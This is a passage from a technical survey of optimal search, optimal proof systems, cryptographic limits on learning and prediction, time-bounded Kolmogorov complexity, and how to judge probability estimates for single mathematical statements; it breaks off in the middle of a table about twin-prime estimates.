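This factor doesn't depend on x, so the search is optimal up to a constant, as Levin stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* in 1973. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, describe a consequence published by Yuri Gurevich, that universal search for assignments that satisfy a logical formula runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas exactly if P = NP. So if P = NP, we can already write down a polynomial-time algorithm for this task, without knowing which of the programs it runs finds the assignments.

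In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber attribute the method's limited practical use to its huge constant factor. They reduce it by giving short codes to programs made of a few powerful instructions suited to the task, which helps only if someone already knows what kind of program is likely to work.

### Searching for proofs of correctness

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the check of each answer with a proof that the program is always right. His algorithm starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and divides its time between three processes. One takes 10% of the time and goes through all formal proofs, looking for proofs that some program p gives the same answers as the original within a time bound t(x). Another 10% goes to computing these bounds for the given x. The remaining 80%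 goes to running the program with the lowest bound found so far. The total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The large factor on the running time has shrunk to 5, but the cost of searching through proofs has moved into c. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on c exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps.

The method also works for problems whose answers cannot be checked quickly, such as yes-or-no questions. However, its speed is guaranteed only relative to programs that have proofs of correctness and of their time bounds. This restriction avoids a conflict with Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the proof system inside the algorithm cannot prove the algorithm correct, because such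 a proof would also establish the system's own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

### Answers without a certificate

Levin's original method fails on yes-or-no questions because the search cannot check a bare "no". If it accepted the first answer any program printed, a short program that always prints "no" would usually answer first. A search for satisfying assignments avoids this mistake but never stops on an unsatisfiable formula. Trying all 2ⁿ assignments in parallel makes it stop eventually, but it may be slower than other methods.

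Even when the answer is yes, finding a certificate can take much longer than deciding whether one exists. For each number N, there is a formula whose satisfying assignments are the ways of writing N as a product of two smaller numbers. A fast primality test can tell whether this formula is satisfiable, but universal search must find the factors before it stops. If factoring is hard, universal search is much slower on these formulas than the best decision program. Chen and Flum prove a more general version, which assumes only that some problem outside P has short certificates for both yes and no answers.

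A search program can find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and using a decision program to check each time whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. But the decision program may take much longer on these new formulas than on the original. Chen and Flum therefore compare universal search's running time on a formula with the decision program's longest running time on any satisfiable formula of the same length or shorter. This is a weaker guarantee than matching the decision program's speed on every formula.

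For some problems, an instance checker can replace certificates. An instance checker is an efficient randomised algorithm that tests a program's answer to one question by running the program on further questions. Suppose a program outputs that two networks differ by more than the names of their points. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the two networks do differ, a correct program outputs yes exactly when the checker picked the first network. If they don't, the shuffled network gives no clue to which one the checker picked, so any program gives a wrong answer with probability 1/2 in each round. After 40 rounds, the chance that any of a million wrong programs has passed is less than one in a million. To check an answer that the networks match, the checker uses the program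 to find the matching points one by one.

Kosoy and Appel mention that Boaz Barak used instance checkers to construct optimal algorithms for yes-or-no problems. His method covers the complete problems for exponential time, which are among the hardest solvable in 2^poly(n) steps. Checking an answer requires answers to further questions, so the algorithm's running time also depends on how fast a rival program solves those. Nobody knows of an instance checker for satisfiability.

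### Proof systems and acceptors

A tautology is a logical formula that is true under every assignment, such as "a or not-a". Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system for tautologies as a polynomial-time function f whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. A string w is a proof of the formula f(w). The definition covers textbook systems of axioms and rules as well as truth tables, where the proof of a formula with n variables lists all 2ⁿ assignments. A proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose no answers all have short certificates.

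A proof system, which may prove only true statements, is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system for the same statements. It is p-optimal if, in addition, a polynomial-time program can translate proofs from any other system into it. An acceptor for a set of statements is an algorithm that halts on the true ones and runs forever on the false ones. An acceptor A is optimal if, for every other acceptor B, its running time on every true statement x is at most a polynomial in B's running time and the length of x.

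Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1989 that tautologies have a p-optimal proof system if and only if they have an optimal acceptor. One direction of the proof builds the acceptor from a p-optimal system P. Given a formula x, the acceptor uses universal search to look for a string w with P(w) = x and halts when it finds one. For any other acceptor B, the record of B's run on x can serve as a proof of x. This defines a proof system, so some efficient program translates its proofs into P-proofs. Running B and translating the record is therefore one way to find a P-proof of x, and universal search is slower than this by at most a constant factor.

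For the other direction, suppose that A is an optimal acceptor. For every candidate proof system g and length n, one can write a formula S(g, n) which is a tautology exactly if g proves no false statement with an n-bit proof. For a fixed correct g, these formulas are easy to recognise by their form, so some acceptor accepts them all almost at once. Since A is optimal, it must accept them in polynomial time too. In the new proof system, a proof consists of g, a g-proof w, and the record of A accepting S(g, n), where n is the length of w. The system checks the record and outputs g(w). It never proves a false statement, because A accepts S(g, n) only if g is reliable at that length. Any g-proof is easy to translate by adding the record. (Extra padding makes the new proof long enough for the system to run g in polynomial time.)

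The proof shows that the only obstacle is knowing which systems to trust. Cook and Krajíček found in 2007 that one bit of advice for each proof length removes this obstacle, because the bit can record whether a system g is reliable on n-bit proofs. The length of the whole proof encodes both g and n, so each pair has its own bit.

### Do optimal systems exist?

Every nonempty set in NP has an optimal proof system, because the certificates serve as short proofs. Nobody knows of a set outside NP that has one. Jochen Messner proved that the hardest problems in coNE have none. NE is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a certificate checkable in 2^(O(n)) steps, and coNE is the same for no answers. Egidy (2026) points out in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* that the hardest coNE problems do have optimal proof systems with one bit of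 advice.

Larry Stockmeyer's example shows how to prove that a problem has no optimal acceptor. The problem consists of the codes of all programs that do not accept their own code c within 2^|c| steps, where |c| is the length of c. An acceptor B for this set must accept its own code, because otherwise the code would be in the set and B would have missed it. Since B's code is therefore in the set, B must take more than 2^|c| steps to accept it. Adding useless instructions to B gives infinitely many longer codes on which B is just as slow. A new acceptor can recognise these codes and accept them immediately, so B isn't optimal.

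Krajíček and Pudlák showed that tautologies have an optimal proof system if NE = coNE. For a fixed g, the pair (g, n) takes only about log n bits to write down. An n-bit proof of a false statement certifies that g is unreliable at length n, and its size is exponential in the length of the pair. If NE = coNE, the claim that g is reliable at length n also has certificates of size polynomial in n, and these can replace the record of the acceptor's run. Köbler, Messner and Torán later weakened the assumption to the corresponding equality for doubly exponential time.

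An optimal system would simplify one approach to proving NP ≠ coNP, because showing that this one system needs very long proofs would be enough. A p-optimal system would also imply that the class UP has complete problems, which nobody has proved. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured that tautologies have no optimal system. Egidy and Glaßer note in *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) that no widely believed assumption, such as NP ≠ coNP, has settled the question.

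Oracles help explain why, because a proof that still works when all algorithms can consult the same oracle cannot establish a statement that fails for some oracle. The table lists constructions for problems solvable with polynomial memory, according to whether the levels of the polynomial hierarchy remain distinct.

| Polynomial hierarchy | None of these problems outside NP has an optimal system | All nonempty ones have p-optimal systems |
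|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many levels | Egidy and Glaßer | Egidy |
| Collapses | Egidy | Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) |

Since all four combinations occur, a proof of this kind cannot use what happens to the hierarchy to settle the question for tautologies. For their entry, Egidy and Glaßer consider two cases for each proof system f. If they can add to the oracle short proofs that f does not use, f isn't optimal. If f uses every short proof they might add, a nondeterministic machine can guess such proofs, which puts f's problem in NP.

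Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, asks whether a proof that no optimal system exists would have to be constructive. A recursive jump operator is a program that turns any proof system into another that the first cannot match to within a polynomial. If such a program exists, no system is optimal. Egidy proves that the problems covered by Messner's theorem all have recursive jump operators. But he constructs an oracle relative to which tautologies have neither an optimal system nor a recursive jump operator. For each candidate operator, the construction uses a proof system that computes which system the operator would turn it into and then imitates that system, so the operator fails on it.

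### Allowing a small fraction of errors

Optimal acceptors exist for every set whose true statements a program can list, if they may accept a few false statements. Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues (2010), in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with applications to proof complexity*, assume that an efficient program can sample false statements. For claims that a formula is unsatisfiable, the program can choose an assignment and then draw random clauses that the assignment satisfies. The resulting formula is satisfiable, so the claim is false.

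An acceptor receives a statement x and a number d. It must accept every true statement, but may accept a randomly drawn false one with probability below 1/d. The final definition separates errors due to the statement from those due to the acceptor's coin tosses, which changes only constants. For an n-bit statement, the optimal acceptor runs the first n/2 programs in parallel, along with a slow method that makes no errors. If a program accepts x after T steps, the acceptor draws 2n³d³ false statements and runs the program on each for T steps. It uses the program's result only if the program accepted at most a fraction 1/(2dn) of these false statements.

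For n = 100 and d = 10, this means drawing two billion false statements and tolerating one acceptance in 2,000. A program that passes adds at most about 1/500 to the total error, so all 50 programs together stay within the permitted 10%. The acceptor runs each program at a setting meant to keep its error rate below 1/4,000, half the tolerated rate, so that a correct program almost always passes. The test takes time polynomial in n, d and T, so the acceptor is at most polynomially slower than any rival, including one that never errs, once n is large enough for the rival to be among the programs tested.

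We can estimate a program's average error rate from a sample of false statements, but no sample can confirm that the program never accepts a false statement. The acceptor needs no examples of true statements, because a program that misses them only slows it down, and other programs may still accept them.

These acceptors can be slow even though they are optimal. Suppose the true statements have the form "no seed of this generator produces the string y", and the false ones come from running the generator on random seeds. An efficient acceptor would accept almost all random strings but few of the generator's outputs, so it would tell the two apart. If the generator is pseudorandom, no efficient acceptor exists, and an optimal one is only guaranteed to be at most polynomially slower than any other. Hirsch and colleagues prove that problems in coNP without efficient acceptors of this kind exist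 if and only if there are functions that are one-way for infinitely many input lengths. They could not show that allowing errors also gives optimal proof systems in general.

### Time, proof length and accuracy

Universal search, optimal proof systems and optimal estimators are each judged against every alternative of some kind, but they minimise different quantities. Each needs a way to keep unreliable alternatives from coming out best.

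| Quantity to minimise | What must be correct | What plays the checker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find an answer | Every answer | The function g, applied to each proposed answer |
| Length of proofs | Every proved statement | Evidence that a rival system proves nothing false |
| Brier score within a time limit | No single answer | Sampled questions with estimated answers, or advice that names the best program |

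Hirsch and colleagues' acceptors minimise time, like universal search, but rely on samples, like Kosoy and Appel's estimator. Acceptors need only samples of false statements, because they make errors only on those. The estimator needs sampled questions with their answers, because a Brier score depends on the answers to all questions. But it can use a program that is often wrong, as long as the program's predictions have the lowest average error.

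Universal search and the estimator also deal differently with the time needed to try all programs. Universal search can use a long program on the first question, but only with a huge slowdown. The estimator keeps to its time limit and leaves long programs out until its budget is large enough. For a hidden square root modulo a 600-digit N, universal search would run until it found a root, while the constant estimator answers 1/2 at once.

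## What cryptography rules out for efficient prediction

If factoring is hard, an efficient predictor can't improve on the constant estimate of 1/2 for the parity of a hidden square root modulo N, even after seeing a million other squares modulo the same N with the parities of their roots. The examples don't help because the predictor could have produced them itself by choosing the roots first and squaring them. Cryptographers know many other short, fixed rules that no efficient predictor can learn from examples.

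### Learning a rule from examples

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model of learning from examples in 1984. An unknown rule f from a known class assigns 0 or 1 to every n-bit string. The learner receives examples (x, f(x)), with x drawn from some distribution, and outputs a hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must agree with f on all but a fraction ε of fresh strings from the same distribution. The learner must succeed for every rule in the class, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the rule. A weak learner only has to be right more than half the time, by a margin of one over a polynomial.

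A learner with unlimited time needs few examples. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If each rule has an s-bit description, there are at most 2ˢ candidates, so the probability that any bad one fits all the examples is at most 2ˢ·e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (s·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε

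*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) presents this argument as a form of Occam's razor. For a 128-bit description and ε = δ = 0.01, about 9,300 examples are enough, and the learner can output any candidate that fits them all. But finding such a candidate is hard. Testing all 2¹²⁸ candidates at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

### Pseudorandom functions

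Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1984 that in some cases no efficient method can replace this search. A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_u, one for each key u, that are easy to compute from the key. If the key is random, no polynomial-time test can distinguish f_u from a completely random function with more than negligible advantage, even if the test can query the function at any inputs.

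The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. Let G₀(u) and G₁(u) be the two halves of the generator's output on seed u. To compute f_u(101), one applies G₁ to u, then G₀, then G₁, and outputs the last bit of the result. The input describes a path through a tree. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but computing the value at one leaf takes only 128 runs of the generator. The security proof is a hybrid argument that replaces the generator's outputs with random strings, level by level.

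An efficient learner for these rules would break their security. Suppose it is given a million random examples and then predicts the value at a fresh input with 51% success. A test can run the learner on examples of an unknown function and check one prediction. If the function is f_u for a random key, the prediction is right 51% of the time. If the function is completely random, the prediction is right half the time, because the examples contain no information about the fresh input unless it was among them, which has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³³. The test therefore has an advantage of 0.01, which the definition rules out.

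The earlier argument for hard-core bits shows that a predictor with a Brier score of 1/4 − η would give guesses that are right with probability at least 1/2 + η. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can score more than negligibly below 1/4 on such a rule. With unlimited computation and 9,300 examples of a rule with a 128-bit key, a predictor can achieve an expected score of at most 0.02, and its expected score approaches 0 as the number of examples grows.

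### Formulas and small circuits

Computing a pseudorandom function may take a fairly complicated circuit. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant proved hardness results for three classes of simpler rules: polynomial-size logical formulas, finite automata, and constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble small neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these classes, even a weak one, could be used to break RSA, factor products of two primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and recognise squares modulo a composite number. If any of these tasks is hard, no efficient learner exists for any of the three classes, whatever form its hypotheses take.

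Someone who knows that N = 7,614,829 factors as 271 × 28,099 can compute the secret exponent (270 × 28,098 + 4)/8 = 948,308. For example, raising 3,053,873 to this power modulo N gives its hidden root, 4,000,000. The exponent therefore provides a fixed rule for computing the root's parity.

The rule becomes simple enough for a formula if the question includes y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, up to y to the power 2¹⁹, all modulo N. The exponent has ten 1s in binary, so the rule only has to multiply ten of the twenty listed numbers modulo N and read off the last bit. Circuits of logarithmic depth can do this, and every such circuit has an equivalent polynomial-size formula. The extra powers do not help the learner, who could have computed them from y.

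In this example, the inputs come from an unusual distribution. Michael Kharitonov showed in 1993 that constant-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates are hard to learn even from uniformly random inputs, if factoring n-bit numbers takes at least 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c > 0. In 2016, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz assumed instead that no efficient algorithm can prove most random lists of clauses unsatisfiable, even when the lists are fairly long. They showed that, under this assumption, an "or" of several "and"s is hard to learn.

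### Parity with noise

A parity rule labels an n-bit string x by adding the bits at a secret set of positions modulo 2. Each example gives one linear equation for the secret, so Gaussian elimination finds it from slightly more than n examples. But suppose noise flips each label independently with probability 10%. Elimination adds many equations together, and the sum of k noisy labels is right with probability only (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. For k = 500, this exceeds one half by less than 10⁻⁴⁸.

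Nobody knows an efficient way around this difficulty. An algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000 takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. Predicting the labels even slightly better than chance is as hard as finding the secret, because Goldreich and Levin's method for hard-core bits could turn such a predictor into a short list of candidates. Testing the candidates on fresh examples would then identify the right one.

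The table compares the best Brier scores when examples are plentiful. For noisy parities, a predictor with unlimited computation finds the secret and outputs 0.9 or 0.1, which gives a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Rule | Unlimited predictor | Efficient predictor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity without noise | 0 | 0 | None |
| Parity with 10% noise | 0.09 | 0.25 | Noisy parities are hard to learn |
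| Parity of a hidden root | 0 | 0.25 | Factoring is hard |
| Pseudorandom function | 0 | 0.25 | One-way functions exist |

### Prediction without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin argued in 1990 that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can extrapolate any sequence that an efficient program produces from coin tosses. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a formal version of their theorem, in which this universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

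Suppose the predictor has the program and the beginning of its output. It inverts the program to find a sequence of coin tosses that would have produced this beginning, then runs the program on that sequence to get the next bit. It must choose the sequence at random from all those that fit. If 30% of them lead to a 1, it predicts 1 with probability 30%.

If the program is unknown, the predictor instead inverts a universal machine whose random input supplies both the program and its coin tosses. An s-bit program is drawn with probability about 2⁻ˢ. This is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, in which the true program starts with a small weight but gains weight relative to other programs whenever it predicts the data better than they do.

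Impagliazzo and Levin did not give the details of the algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) worked them out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* and applied the result to several kinds of learning. In one application, Eve overhears messages between Alice and Bob, who share an s-bit secret and may change their internal states after each message. Eve has to imitate Bob's next message so well that Alice cannot tell the difference. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had shown in 2006 that Eve can do this if one-way functions do not exist and she knows Alice's and Bob's programs. In the new version, Eve no longer needs to know the programs, and for s = 1,000 and permitted errors of ε = δ = 0.1, she needs on the order of a million messages instead of a billion.

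Hirahara and Nanashima prove that this task, learning from noisy labels and several other tasks are all feasible on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist. They suggest renaming Pessiland, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, "Learnabilica".

### Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If a generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed to a million bits, each output has complexity of about 1,000 when t is large enough to run the generator. A string of a million coin tosses almost always has complexity close to a million.

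In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The time limit t can be any polynomial slightly larger than n.

One direction uses the function that picks a random length ℓ, runs a random ℓ-bit program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with what the program printed. Anyone who can invert this function can find Kᵗ(x) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter finds a program for x. An inverter that works only on typical outputs of the function is enough to do this for most random strings. Every n-bit x has a program of at most n + c bits that just prints it, so the probability that the function outputs x together with Kᵗ(x) is at least 1/((n + c)·2ᶜ) times the probability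 of drawing x uniformly at random. For n = 1,000 and c = 10, an inverter that fails on one output in a billion therefore fails on at most about one random string in a thousand.

The other direction is harder to prove. An algorithm that computes Kᵗ can recognise a generator's outputs, but these are usually so rare that an algorithm could be right about almost every string and still be wrong about all of them. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator whose outputs are only O(log n) bits longer than its seeds and make up a noticeable share of all strings.

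Finding a short program is hard under the same assumption. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, an efficient program can sample strings of ℓ² bits that have fast programs of about ℓ bits, but no efficient algorithm can find fast programs of even ℓ²/2 bits for them. With ℓ = 1,000, the strings have a million bits and fast programs of about 1,000 bits, but an efficient algorithm can't find even a 500,000-bit one. If it could, it could distinguish the sampled strings from random strings, which have no such programs.

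### Predicting every efficient program

The 2023 results concern secrets that an efficient process chooses at random. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives a prediction algorithm that works for every efficient program, including ones that no efficient process would produce. It assumes that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the complexity of strings. For every n-bit string x and every t, the estimate must lie, with high probability, between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest that does so within t steps. This assumption holds if NP is easy on average, as in Heuristica. It fails if one-way functions exist, because the estimates would distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom generator from random strings.

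In their theorem, an unknown randomised program of s bits prints strings x₁, …, xₘ within t steps. After seeing the first i − 1 strings, the algorithm outputs a random guess for the next. If m is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ) and i is a random round, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution of this guess is within ε of the true distribution of xᵢ given the earlier strings. (The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.)

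For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the number of rounds is

1,000/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000,000

times the constant, which is at least 34 in the proof. If each string is a single bit, the algorithm's probability for a 1 is within 0.1 of the correct one in at least 90% of rounds on average, which adds at most 0.01 to the Brier score in those rounds. The remaining rounds could each add up to 1, so the theorem allows an average loss of about 0.11.

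The main obstacle is computational depth, roughly the difference between Kᵗ(x) and K(x). A string is deep if it has a short description but computing the string from that description takes a very long time. An example could be the last 1,000 bits of a calculation that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. An efficient process almost never produces a deep string, but a program can have one written into its code and print it in every round. The 2023 algorithm takes time exponential in the depth of the data, so it could need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for data with 1,000 bits of depth.

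The 2025 algorithm avoids this by dividing the sequence into blocks and splitting the past into advice and context. The advice is the data from all completed blocks, not a string that depends only on the size parameter, and candidate programs can read it without penalty. The context is the strings already seen in the current block, which a candidate's output has to match. The algorithm extrapolates from the context. If a deep string has appeared in an earlier block, candidates can copy it from the advice instead of computing it again.

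Suppose t is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion steps. Ignoring constants, the algorithm uses s/log₂t = 25 blocks of log₂t/(ε²δ) = 40,000 strings each. To predict string 410,000, it uses the first 400,000 strings as advice and the next 9,999 as context.

It also needs the context, which rules out, within a block, candidates that ignore the advice and print arbitrary strings. With advice alone, these candidates would keep a fixed share of the probability forever, and the prediction would still be off by a constant even if the source had printed the same string a million times.

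The proof measures the error by the number of extra bits needed to record the data using the algorithm's probabilities instead of the true ones. In the example, the average is about s/25 + log₂t = 80 extra bits per block, or 0.002 per string. The expected number of extra bits per string can therefore exceed 0.02 in at most a tenth of rounds. In the other rounds, a standard inequality implies that the two distributions differ by at most 0.083.

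This accounting requires that describing the blocks in sequence, each with the help of the earlier ones, takes few more bits than describing them all together. This rule holds for K, but it can fail for time-limited programs. If f is a one-way permutation, describing x and then f(x) takes about n bits. Describing f(x) first also takes about n bits for a typical x, and recovering x from it efficiently takes more information. *Synergies Between Complexity Theory and Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of results showing that time-bounded versions of the rule fail on average if and only if one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima prove the version they need from their assumption about complexity estimates.

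### The price of covering every program

By the same accounting, the average depth of a block, given the earlier ones, is at most a constant times log t, but a fraction δ of the blocks may be about 1/δ times deeper. The running time is exponential in the depth, so it becomes polynomial in t^(1/δ) and 1/ε. For any fixed δ, this is polynomial in t, but the exponent 1/δ can be large. For t = 2⁴⁰ and δ = 0.1, t^(1/δ) is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, and for δ = 0.01 the exponent rises from 10 to 100. Hirahara and Nanashima identify this as the only step that keeps their algorithm from being fully polynomial.

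If the strings are independent draws from one distribution, repeated runs of the algorithm can remove the dependence. Each run uses fresh data and δ = 1/4, and the number of runs is proportional to log(1/δ) for the target δ. The final result is chosen from the largest group of results that agree with one another.

Covering every program also requires a stronger assumption than the 2023 results do. The absence of one-way functions corresponds to the existence of an algorithm for Kᵗ that may make undetected errors on a few strings, as in HeurP. The 2025 assumption is equivalent to the existence of an algorithm for Kᵗ that fails only by answering "don't know", as in AvgP.

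Under the stronger assumption, the algorithm can learn any polynomial-time rule with an s-bit description, even from noisy labels. In Heuristica, noisy parities would therefore be easy to learn. If the rule and the distribution of its inputs together take 1,000 bits to describe, and ε is 0.1, the algorithm needs on the order of 100,000 examples. The bound for an earlier method, to which Goldberg, Kabanets and colleagues contributed, is on the order of 10¹⁷ examples, though that method can handle some kinds of noise that the new one cannot.

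### Results from 2026

Goldberg and colleagues arrange five learning tasks in order of difficulty, from extrapolating the output of every efficient program down to weakly predicting a randomly chosen circuit. An efficient algorithm for any of them gives one for all the easier ones. If secure cryptography exists, even the easiest task has no efficient algorithm. Goldberg and colleagues do not know whether being able to estimate Kᵗ would make NP easy on average (the scenario called Heuristica), so the assumption behind the 2025 algorithm may be weaker than assuming Heuristica.

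They also note that these results do not conflict with the success of machine learning. The tasks involve unrestricted circuits, and nobody has shown that the learning algorithms used in practice can handle those.

Some restricted rules can be learned even if one-way functions exist. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees a sequence of data points and must predict the label of each one. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the points, which may depend on one another in complicated ways. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. The paper gives one algorithm whose share of wrong predictions tends to zero for every such process.

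The algorithm samples whole sequences from a distribution that gives some weight to every efficient process. It does not have to continue a given sequence, which would be hard if one-way functions exist. Its running time over T rounds is polynomial in Tᵈ, where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. This is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with given labels. It can be practical for a class with d = 2. For a pseudorandom function with 128-bit keys, d can be as large as 128, and the subroutine would have to find the key.

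### An optimal predictor that has learned nothing

Questions about pseudorandom functions are samplable in Kosoy and Appel's sense, because a program can choose a random key, compute some examples, and ask for the function's value at a new input, which it can also compute. Their sampling estimator is therefore optimal on these questions, whether or not one-way functions exist. If one-way functions do exist, the estimator's Brier score is about 0.25 for most time budgets, and always predicting 1/2 does just as well, so the estimator is optimal even though it has learned nothing about the function from the examples.

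If one-way functions do not exist, the 2023 learner can predict the same questions almost perfectly, given enough examples. The estimator must do nearly as well as this learner, so its score must come close to 0 at most budgets. The estimator's code is the same whether or not one-way functions exist, so its optimality does not determine whether its score is near 0 or near 0.25, and no one can currently prove which. The 2015 algorithm for the Benford test has a similar limitation, because it is guaranteed only to find how often statements are true in a pattern that quick selection rules cannot break down further.

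If one-way functions exist, an efficient predictor's failure doesn't show whether a sequence is random or follows a rule. The predictor would score near 0.25 both on coin tosses and on the output of a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key. A predictor with unlimited computing power would soon score close to 0 on the pseudorandom sequence but would remain at 0.25 on the coin tosses. An efficient observer who could tell the two sequences apart would have broken the pseudorandom function.

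## Judging a prediction about a single statement

Suppose a bounded predictor gives 99% to the claim that 3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1. Neither the Benford test nor the theory of optimal estimators counts this as a mistake, because both constrain predictors only in the limit. A critic can turn this into a general objection:

1. An asymptotic criterion allows any answers to a finite set of questions.
2. People will only ever ask finitely many questions.
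3. Therefore, no prediction that anyone ever makes can violate such a criterion.

The first premise follows from the definitions. If a predictor passes the Benford test, so does a copy that gives arbitrary answers to the first million sentences. An optimal estimator stays optimal if someone replaces all its answers at sizes up to 1,000, because the permitted shortfall can be large at finitely many sizes. The second premise is hard to deny, and the conclusion follows.

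Defenders can reply that the criteria apply to programs, which would also give answers to questions nobody will ask. But two programs could give the same answers to every question anyone ever asks, even though only one of them meets the criteria.

### One statement in many classes

It seems natural to judge a single prediction by how often similar statements are true. For example, in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Gowers (2023) takes the five digits 06441 from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and adds them to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so he gives 1,006,441 a 7% chance of being prime. He then checks and finds that it is prime.

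Gowers treats his number, 1,006,441, as one of many he could have obtained from digits with no relevant pattern. But it also belongs to other classes. It is odd, and about 14% of odd numbers of this size are prime. It is also not divisible by 3 or 5, and about 27% of the odd numbers of this size with that property are prime. The statement "1,006,441 is prime" does not determine which frequency to use, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

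"There are no odd perfect numbers" is a harder case. Kosoy and Appel set it aside because a bet on it might never be settled. A search could find an odd perfect number after a very long time, but it could never confirm that there are none. A proof would settle the bet only for someone completely certain that the axioms are consistent, and Kosoy and Appel argue that this confidence may rest on experience.

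Their theory gives no useful answer if the question is this one sentence at every size. As with the Benford sentences, each size then has only one correct answer, so an optimal estimator must give that answer a probability close to 1, and nobody knows which answer it is. Placing the sentence in a sequence doesn't help. The claims "no odd number below 10ⁿ is perfect" are either true for every n or false from some n onwards, so the fraction that are true tends to 1 or 0, depending on whether an odd perfect number exists.

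### Finite bounds and short programs

One reply to the objection replaces limits with explicit numbers, as cryptographers do when they estimate how many steps breaking a key of a given length takes. Suppose no program can guess the parity of a hidden square root modulo a random 600-digit N with more than 50.0001% success in 10²⁰ steps. By the earlier argument for hard-core bits, no predictor with about that much time can beat the constant 1/2 by more than 0.000001 in Brier score. A predictor that always answers 0.9 scores 0.41, while the constant 1/2 scores 0.25, so always answering 0.9 is a mistake at this size, whatever happens in the limit.

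Nobody has proved a bound of this kind. Even if someone did, it would apply to an average over random questions, not to one particular hidden root. The claim about odd perfect numbers has no distribution to average over.

Another reply is to prefer the reference classes that short programs can define, as the 2015 algorithm for the Benford test does. This excludes most artificial classes, such as 1,006,441 together with 99 arbitrary composite numbers, because a program would have to list their members. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If translating between two languages adds at most 1,000 bits, the choice of language makes no difference in the limit, but on finitely many questions it can reverse the order of two classes whose programs differ by 10 bits.

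### Judging the arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a different standard, which judges an estimate by the arguments behind it. While a proof verifier checks whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid, a heuristic estimator takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess based on them. New arguments can change the guess. For a yes-or-no statement, the quantity is its truth value and the guess is a probability.

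The main rule is the presumption of independence. If no argument shows how two events are related, the estimator multiplies their probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and that of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x from 2 to a million gives about 6,247 pairs. (The simpler formula N/(ln N)² gives 5,239, but the ratio of the two tends to 1 as N grows.)

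The events are in fact dependent. Treating the two numbers as independent gives a probability of 1/4 that both are odd, but the correct probability is 1/2, so the estimate doubles. Independence also gives a probability of 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. The correct probability is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the estimate is multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For a larger prime p, the factor is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

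| Primes taken into account | New factor | Estimated twin primes below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
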